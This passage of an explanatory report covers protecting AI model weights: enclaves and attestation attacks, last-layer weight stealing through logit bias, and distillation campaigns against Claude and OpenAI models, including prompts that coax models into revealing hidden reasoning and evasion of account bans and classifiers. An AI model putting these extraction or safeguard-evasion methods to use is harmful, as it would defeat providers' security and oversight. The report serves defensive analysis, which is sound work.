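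California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers of leading models must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could describe modest security and still comply. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

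The two texts also have different rules for reporting a theft. A company that has signed the EU Code has to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts stolen weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury.

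## Can weights run on hardware the provider does not own?

Weights can run on another company's hardware, and they already do. Keeping that company from reading them is much harder than protecting them in the provider's own data centre, because the host of rented or customer-owned hardware decides who enters the building and who logs in to the machines.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, treats this as a problem between three parties. The provider wants to hide the weights from the host and the user. The user wants to hide the prompt and the answer from the provider and the host. The host wants to assure both of them that it can't read the weights, the prompt or the answer. None of them wants to rely on the others' honesty, but the chips need the weights and the prompt in readable form to do the calculation. Methods for computing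 directly on encrypted numbers can't yet handle models of this size at a useful speed.

The usual answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data and code in memory and shields them from the machine's owner. The shielded area, called an enclave, can hold a whole virtual machine on recent server processors, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

### From encrypted file to answer

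Suppose a provider wants to run its model on a bank's server without letting the bank copy it. The provider first encrypts the weights and sends the bank the encrypted file. This protects the weights only if the encryption holds for as long as they need to stay secret, because a thief could copy the file now and decrypt it later if the key leaks or the cipher fails. It also works only if nobody can find a readable copy elsewhere, such as in a backup. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, says that fine-tuning and other late stages of training need the same protection as inference.

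The bank's server then starts the enclave. The enclave's security depends on a secret inside the chip, called the hardware root of trust. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the factory burns a unique key into each NVIDIA H100, and only one component can read it. The provider has to assume that the manufacturer handled these secrets properly and that nobody can extract them.

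The next step is attestation, in which the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave and signs it with a key derived from the chip's secret. The provider compares this fingerprint with that of the program it approved. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that this proves which code was loaded but not that the code is correct, so the provider still has to check that the program won't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that all three parties inspect the source code and each build the program themselves to confirm that they get exactly the same file.

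If the fingerprint matches, a key server sends the enclave the key that decrypts the weights. The server encrypts this message with a fresh public key from the enclave's signed statement, so the bank's machines can relay it but can't read it.

This step assumes that the key server is secure. If it belongs to the cloud company that hosts the model, that company could bypass the server's rules, and a thief who took over the provider's administrator account could edit them. The provider can run its own key server instead, but then it has to build one securely and connect to it over an outside network. For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for the enclave to generate the key and never release it. The key server also has to reject old enclave programs with known flaws, or an attacker could start one of them.

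The enclave then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU, the chip that does most of the calculation. The processor's memory and the link to the GPU stay encrypted. But the GPU's own memory holds the weights in readable form, and the hardware only controls which code may read them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) warns that someone who physically probed that memory could recover the weights. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Gu and colleagues consider them difficult, because the memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, and opening the package is likely to ruin the chip.

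The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's design can expose the GPU. Outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's part, since most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design from patents and intercepted messages between its components.

Finally, the provider has to assume that only the answer leaves the enclave. An enclave that contains a full operating system has the usual software flaws. *RealmEye* (2026) warns that an attacker who exploits one can copy the weights from inside, where the hardware barrier doesn't protect them.

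This arrangement could also preserve the provider's refusals on the bank's server. If the approved program includes the provider's classifiers, and the key server gives the key only to that program, the bank can't run the model without them. Monitoring is harder, because the bank controls the network connection and can cut it. The provider could design the program to stop when it loses contact, but some customers want their own servers so they can work offline.

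### What the protection costs

Confidential computing need not slow a model much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The calculations ran at normal speed, and the loss came from encrypting commands and data as they moved between chips.

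The performance loss depends heavily on setup. A single GPU lost 35 to 39% with standard serving software, but patches and better settings reduced that to below 1%. Training on eight GPUs still had a loss of 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they note that NVIDIA reports a similar result for inference.

Jain and colleagues cite a higher added delay, roughly 10 to 20%, and say that most inference still runs without the protection. If the lower figures hold up elsewhere, speed will no longer be a good reason to leave it off.

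### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

To protect the large memories of modern servers, Intel and AMD gave up two safeguards. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. An older Intel design for PCs was stronger, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with up to 1 TB now.

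In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited the first of these weaknesses with a device that observes traffic between the processor and its memory. The device used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

Researchers obtained the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation statements, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false statements for machines with no protection. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from another computer, which let them run AI software outside any enclave while passing both companies' checks. For a provider, this is worse than losing the contents of one server's memory, because its key server could send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected computer.

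In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the missing check for up-to-date data, using a device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. On Intel TDX, they read another customer's protected memory and made a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional stronger mode of TDX blocks the memory reads but not the forged attestation. The team says possible attackers include data-centre staff, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and authorities who can compel access.

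Other attacks need no physical access. StackWarp let someone with administrator control of the host run code inside a protected virtual machine. Fabricked let a malicious host read and write all of a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation, and it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and a stolen secret of this kind is presumably very hard to replace.

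| Attack | Access needed | Affected products | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; also defeats NVIDIA's attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Administrator control of the host | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips | AMD: processor updates |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 | AMD: firmware updates, also for Zen 3 and 4 |
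| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

The manufacturers patch against software attacks but decline to fix physical ones. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had released updates for most of the affected chips before the disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a similar response to Fabricked.

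AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies responded the same way to DDRop, which no simple software patch can fix, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A real fix would need new memory-encryption hardware.

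The manufacturers' position is consistent with what they promised, but it is awkward for customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the cloud company usually owns the hardware and also runs the software that manages the virtual machines. Customers are supposed to trust the company with the hardware but not with that software.

Side channels can also leak weights to an attacker who cannot read the memory directly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. The other attacks here mostly targeted keys and virtual machines in general. Nobody in these studies stole a leading company's model, but several of the attacks can read the memory where the weights would be.

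### Proving whose machine it is

Attestation identifies the chip and the code but normally doesn't show who has the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a user's software checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this.

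One remedy is to accept only machines that a trusted organisation has vouched for. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation records the unique number of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The provider's key server would compare that number with the one in the chip's attestation and refuse any unlisted chip. If the organisation sells a machine or discovers a break-in, it can cancel the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware.

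AMD already has a version of this for registered cloud companies, and Intel has one that any owner of its servers should be able to use. Sakurai's version works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Such certificates help against an outsider who buys a server, extracts its keys and pretends to be a major cloud company. They don't help if the organisation's own staff attack the machine or if someone tampered with it before delivery. Sakurai explicitly excludes both cases. The provider must therefore still trust the host, at least to keep its buildings physically secure.

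### Rented clouds and customers' own servers

For a large cloud company, that trust may be reasonable. It guards its buildings, depends on its customers' confidence, and signs contracts that a court can enforce. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which runs AWS's virtual machines, to keep AWS staff out of customers' data. It guarantees this in its service terms, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the review because outsiders can't easily verify such claims themselves.

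A contract mostly helps after a theft, though. It may get the provider compensation, but it can't get the weights back. Jain and colleagues also point out that serving a model exposes its weights for longer than training does. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters. During serving, the provider puts identical copies on rented machines in many places and keeps them in memory while the machines answer millions of requests.

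Their own system, CloakLM, tries to make those copies less useful to a thief by scattering and shuffling the weights in GPU memory, so that someone who captures the raw contents can't easily tell which piece belongs where. It needs no special hardware and runs at nearly full speed. Its designers aim only to make theft harder, and say it would fail against an attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system or can read the map of where the pieces are.

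A closed model is harder to protect on a customer's premises, because the customer controls the building and has as much time as it wants to attack the server. A June 2025 report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists this arrangement as a use of confidential computing. The report came out four months before the TEE.fail disclosure, but it already included physical access among the risks.

Sakurai's certificate would be little help here, because it could confirm that the server belongs to the bank, but the provider already knows that and wants to keep the bank out. RAND's two highest levels also call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say their products don't offer. On-premises confidential computing can still stop a curious administrator or a hacker who gets into the bank's network, but the provider is relying mainly on the contract to protect the weights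 from the bank itself.

### Splitting a model between machines

A provider can avoid handing over a whole model by running only part of it on the user's device. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. The device could run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers to the provider's server, which would run the rest.

These numbers can reveal the prompt. The model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers from a table, so anyone with the table can identify the token from its numbers. Later layers combine information from different tokens, but they must preserve enough meaning for the model to continue the text. An observer who knows the early layers may still be able to work out much of the prompt.

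Someone who sees the numbers going into and out of a layer can also solve for its weights, because most of a layer's work is multiplication. If 3 goes in and 6 comes out, the weight is 2. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output depends on 4,096 unknown weights, so an observer would need about 4,096 sufficiently different examples, with exact numbers. At 50 tokens a second, the model would process that many tokens in under a minute and a half. A safe split must therefore hide some of these numbers or make them less exact.

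*SpliTEE* (2026) is designed to hide the prompt from the provider, while the weights never leave the provider's server. It divides the work between an enclave and ordinary GPUs on that server. The provider can see everything that reaches the GPUs, so the design also uses differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to limit what anyone can learn from the data.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar division, called Talaria. The cloud provider's hardware does every calculation that uses weights, and a confidential virtual machine does the steps that don't, such as choosing the next token. The client can see the pattern of the computation, but the paper says this is not enough to recover the weights under its protocol. The paper assumes that the provider may be curious but will follow the protocol.

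Neither design protects the weights on untrusted hardware, because both keep the weights with the company that already has them. A different approach puts the whole model on the host's machine but shields only part of it in an enclave to save time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies weaknesses in versions of this approach that prepare noise in advance to run faster. Partial protection may not be worthwhile anyway, now that full protection can slow inference by only a few per cent.

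Splitting the model between the server and a device also affects egress limits. The server can still return plain text if the device runs only the first layers, but if the device runs the last layers, the server has to send it activations for every token. Activations take up far more space than text, which rules out a tight limit.

### Models on phones and in browsers

Running a small model on a phone or in a browser puts all its weights on the user's device. This suits models whose makers can accept the weights being copied. The app can encrypt the weights, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, and the device's owner has unlimited physical access to it.

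A model's weights can leak through the hardware it runs on. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier study, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks exactly by recording the data sent between a computer's processor and its GPU. *Kraken* (2026) reviews attacks that targeted a model's structure, weights or inputs by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. These attacks have worked on small embedded chips, reprogrammable chips and GPUs.

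*Kraken* also detected leakage from a language model on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, from farther away than earlier work. This was a proof of concept, and detecting a leak is much easier than recovering billions of weights from it. But according to the paper, an attacker often needs only some of the weights. On an ordinary phone or PC, an attacker often doesn't need such methods, because software may be able to copy the model from storage or memory.

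### What the provider can take back

Running a model on hardware the provider does not own can place it closer to users, keep a bank's documents inside the bank, and spare the provider from building more data centres. But it leaves the provider less able to reverse its decisions later.

| Arrangement | What is outside the provider's control | What the provider can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party cloud without enclaves | Readable weights in the host's machines | Its account and contract, with the host's cooperation |
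| Enclaves in a cloud or on a customer's premises | An encrypted file, and readable weights inside the enclave | The key, which the server needs the next time it loads the model |
| Model split between device and server | The device's share of the weights | The server's share, at once |
| Model on a phone or in a browser | All the weights | Future updates |

Withdrawing a key doesn't stop an enclave that has already loaded the model, unless its program must regularly renew its permission to run. The provider can also keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. This gives an attacker less time to request the key, but it doesn't protect weights that someone has already extracted.

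A provider also cannot repair an extracted copy of the weights. After researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could suspend the model and add a new classifier, but it could have done neither to an extracted copy.

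## How much of a model leaves through its answers?

Even if a provider keeps every copy of its weights on its own servers, customers can learn about the model from its answers. If the answers come with numerical scores, a customer may be able to work out some of the weights. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers, which copies part of what the original can do without copying any of its weights. The loss of weights has been small so far, but the loss through training is much larger, and no provider has found a reliable way to stop it.

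### Working out weights from scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces this field, known as model stealing, to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and others. The early attacks that rebuilt a model's weights worked on small networks. In 2019, Milli and others showed how to rebuild a two-layer network almost bit for bit if the attacker could measure exactly how its output responded to tiny changes in the input. Jagielski and others found in 2020 that ordinary queries were enough to estimate those responses. Neither method works on a chatbot, partly because its input consists of words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.

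Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the other end of the model, with its last layer. By that point, the model has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

The result is one score, or logit, per token, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The attack depends on the hidden vector being much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's LLaMA models, the hidden vector had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens.

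Take a model with a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Suppose its last-layer weights are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "later". If a prompt produces the hidden vector (3, 1), the score for "later" is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Three prompts might give these scores:

| | Hidden vector (secret) | yes | no | maybe | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
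| Prompt 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A customer who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the first minus the second. Every later row will also be a weighted sum of the first two. Rows of four numbers could vary in four independent directions, but these vary in only two, so the hidden size must be 2.

On a real model, the customer collects lists of scores until each new list is almost exactly a mixture of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, a downloadable model with a hidden size of 2,048, this took slightly more than 2,048 lists. The match is never exact because computers round their numbers, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the remaining differences suddenly shrink to the size of rounding errors.

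The same scores also partly reveal the weights. In the first two rows of the table, "yes" has the scores 3 and 1, "no" has 1 and 2, "maybe" has 4 and 3, and "later" has 5 and 0. These scores have the same structure as the true weights, though not the same values. In both, "maybe" is "yes" plus "no", and "later" is twice "yes" minus "no". The customer has recovered the layer in different coordinates, but can't tell from the scores alone which coordinates the model uses, because doubling every hidden number and halving every last-layer weight would leave all the scores the same.

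### What the attack recovered, and the fix

No commercial provider the team knew of returned complete lists of scores. But OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. Offering both was the flaw, because a customer could adjust the scores to bring other tokens into the reported group and eventually reconstruct the whole list.

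Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and learned that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the exact hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its entire last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the team deleted the data afterwards. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren published a related attack in the same month, March 2024, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

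The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. The hidden size is probably more useful to a competitor because it gives a rough idea of how big the whole model is.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A provider can, for example, refuse requests that both adjust token scores and ask for token probabilities. Hiding the probabilities may not be enough if customers can still adjust the scores, because the team also worked on a version of the attack for that case. The mathematics applies to any model with this kind of last layer, so whether the attack works today depends on what the interface returns. Anthropic's interface doesn't return token probabilities.

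Adding random noise to the scores protects the weights better than it protects the hidden size. In the toy model that Khilar (2026) tested in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, which had a hidden size of 64, even noise on the same scale as the scores did not hide this size, but the errors in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

Khilar also gives a reason why nobody has extended the attack to deeper layers. Many different sets of deeper weights can produce exactly the same scores, so an attacker can't tell which set the model has, no matter how many queries they send. In the toy model, one table of weights contained 2,048 numbers, but the outputs depended on only 256 independent combinations of them. Khilar leaves open whether the same limit holds for real models.

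### How distillation copies abilities

Distillation needs only text. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to become more likely to write what the teacher wrote, token by token. The student can have a different size and design, and its weights will not resemble the teacher's.

Providers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that do it secretly with someone else's model, usually in breach of the terms of service.

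Egress limits don't prevent distillation, because the data leaves in ordinary answers to what look like ordinary customers. The amount of data is also small compared with normal traffic. If an exchange has about 500 tokens at 4 bytes each, 16 million exchanges come to 32 GB, which a service that sends out a terabyte a day would send in under an hour.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, has published the most detailed accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

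DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, but it used Claude in several ways. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a checklist. It could then use the grades to train its own model. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

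By June, Anthropic was accusing Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter to two US senators that put the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives over 151 million exchanges for May to July. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

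Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. The requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic says the results helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

The September report covers seven Chinese companies. These are Anthropic's counts for six of them, beside its figures from February:

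| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

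The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

The counts are a poor measure of how much the students learned, because some of the traffic had other purposes. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already distilled.

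### The US advisory and OpenAI's account

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

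The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation, which Anthropic supports with its own records, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

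OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. Some operators copied encrypted blocks of reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write them out, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped that activity by July 28.

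OpenAI attributed a core group of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether all the operators were working together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded or which models the operators targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

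### The replies, and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry answered in more detail, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry calls the accusations baseless and describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accuses the United States of double standards, saying American developers distil Chinese models too. It also objects to the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements, and threatens countermeasures if the United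 States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

The point about double standards has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. However, Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for anyone to download, so a developer doesn't need a false identity to use them.

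American AI companies face criticism at home for training their models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* lists several of the resulting lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over more than seven million pirated books, and music publishers have sued it for $3 billion. OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York.

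Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) replies that the two kinds of copying differ because the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, while authors can sue an American AI company in an American court. It also argues that the US government has a security interest in the matter, regardless of how the companies behaved.

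The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because the pirated books weren't freely offered either. But Anthropic says the proxy networks used stolen credit cards and access keys, which harms people outside the dispute. The objection is strongest against the idea that learning from someone else's text is itself theft.

### How closely does the student match the teacher?

Nobody outside the accused companies can say how much of their models' ability came from distillation. *Just Security* acknowledges that the gain from a campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the ability being copied, the student model's design and how well the developer uses the data. In April 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said only that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S.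 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic says it found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It has a stake in the answer and published no figures with this claim.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. It compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On three sets of maths problems, reinforcement learning alone nearly always produced a more accurate student than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

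The reason seems to be that distillation makes rare successes less rare. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A student model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to strengthen. If distillation raises its success rate to once in 50, that chance rises to 73%. The student is still unreliable, but reinforcement learning can now improve it.

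A distilled model that goes on to learn from its own attempts is not limited to its teacher's level, although it needs the computing power to continue. This weakens the claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. His argument would hold if the student only imitated its teacher.

### How much does a reasoning trace add?

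Before giving its visible answer, a model often works through the problem in a long text called a reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally give customers only a summary of the trace, partly to make distillation less useful.

Distillers behave as if reasoning traces were worth extra effort. Anthropic describes one company that tested over 12,000 requests, trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning in each. Most failed, and the company then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

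Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries protect the reasoning. They had a weak model guess the missing steps from the summary and the answer, then trained a student model on the result. The guesses only had to be useful for training, so they didn't have to match the real trace.

The first test used a downloadable teacher, so the team could compare the guessed traces with real ones. Straight after distillation, the student trained on guesses did worse than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems. On the easiest set, training on guesses sometimes made the student lose more of its existing abilities.

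Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The team had obtained full traces from both models for comparison and reported the weakness to the providers. The method also improved a student model that learned from Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already closed the route to Gemini's full traces, so the team could not make the same comparison.

A full trace therefore seems to add little to a summary plus an answer, at least for maths and for a student that gets further training. This doesn't show that traces add little to a bare answer, because a summary can contain the useful idea in a solution and a maths answer often includes the working. The students also had at most 3 billion weights, and larger ones might learn more from the details of a full trace.

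### Do the safeguards carry over?

As with stolen weights, the checks stay on the server, and only trained refusals could carry over to the student model. The student can learn these only if its training data contains enough of them. A company that collects exchanges about coding will get few refusals, and it can delete the ones it finds.

Anthropic said in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer at all. The September claim is certainly right about checks that run on the server and plausible about trained refusals, though Anthropic gives no measurements. The developer of a distilled model can also add its own safeguards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive answers, probably to train its own models to steer away from topics that China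 censors.

More worryingly, dangerous abilities can transfer indirectly. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model develop dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves nearly everything a model does. If so, refusing to discuss a dangerous skill can't fully prevent it from transferring.

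Refusals still help protect a model's skills from being copied, but a copier can switch to another strong model with weaker safeguards. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and gave up because the cybersecurity classifiers spoiled the results. It moved on to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, where it considered the safeguards weaker.

### Account checks and rate limits

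The simplest defence is to keep distillers from opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the educational, start-up and security-research accounts that distillers most often abused, and it can demand proof of identity from users it suspects. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and ban them together, because distillers soon replace accounts that are banned one at a time. These checks don't stop a distiller who uses a key stolen from a real company, because the account is genuine.

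Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make, but no useful limit would stop these campaigns, because they spread their traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. The users in OpenAI's July spike averaged four requests each in two days.

Alibaba's traffic was much heavier, at about 850 exchanges per account on its busiest day. Even that is not obviously abnormal now that an agent may call the model hundreds of times for one task. A strict limit would also stop some programmers. Limits can still raise the attacker's costs by forcing it to obtain more accounts.

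### Detection across many requests

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an ordinary customer might want. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns and for attempts to extract reasoning. It also shares technical details of the attacks with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

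Javaheri and colleagues think defences of this kind, which judge many related requests together, have more promise than changes to individual answers, but that the existing ones mostly find attacks after they have happened. To stop an attack in progress, the provider has to recognise that requests from different accounts and countries belong together, which the attackers work hard to hide. The software that spreads their requests also compares routes by price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*.

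Purchased transcripts are even harder to detect, because the exchanges come from real people with their own reasons for asking. The provider may see nothing unusual until a vendor has sold the logs.

### Altering the answers

The provider can also try to make its answers less useful for training. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly changing the responses sent to suspected distillers. A study published the same month gives reason to doubt how well this works.

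Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher model's choice of words in a way designed to harm any student model that learns from them. The method also makes the teacher's own answers worse. At the three strengths they tested on a small teacher, it lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

The defence seemed to work straight after distillation, because students trained on altered answers did worse. After reinforcement learning, the students from the defence's two weaker settings nearly caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the altered answers were still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the students, and it also made the teacher too poor to be worth using.

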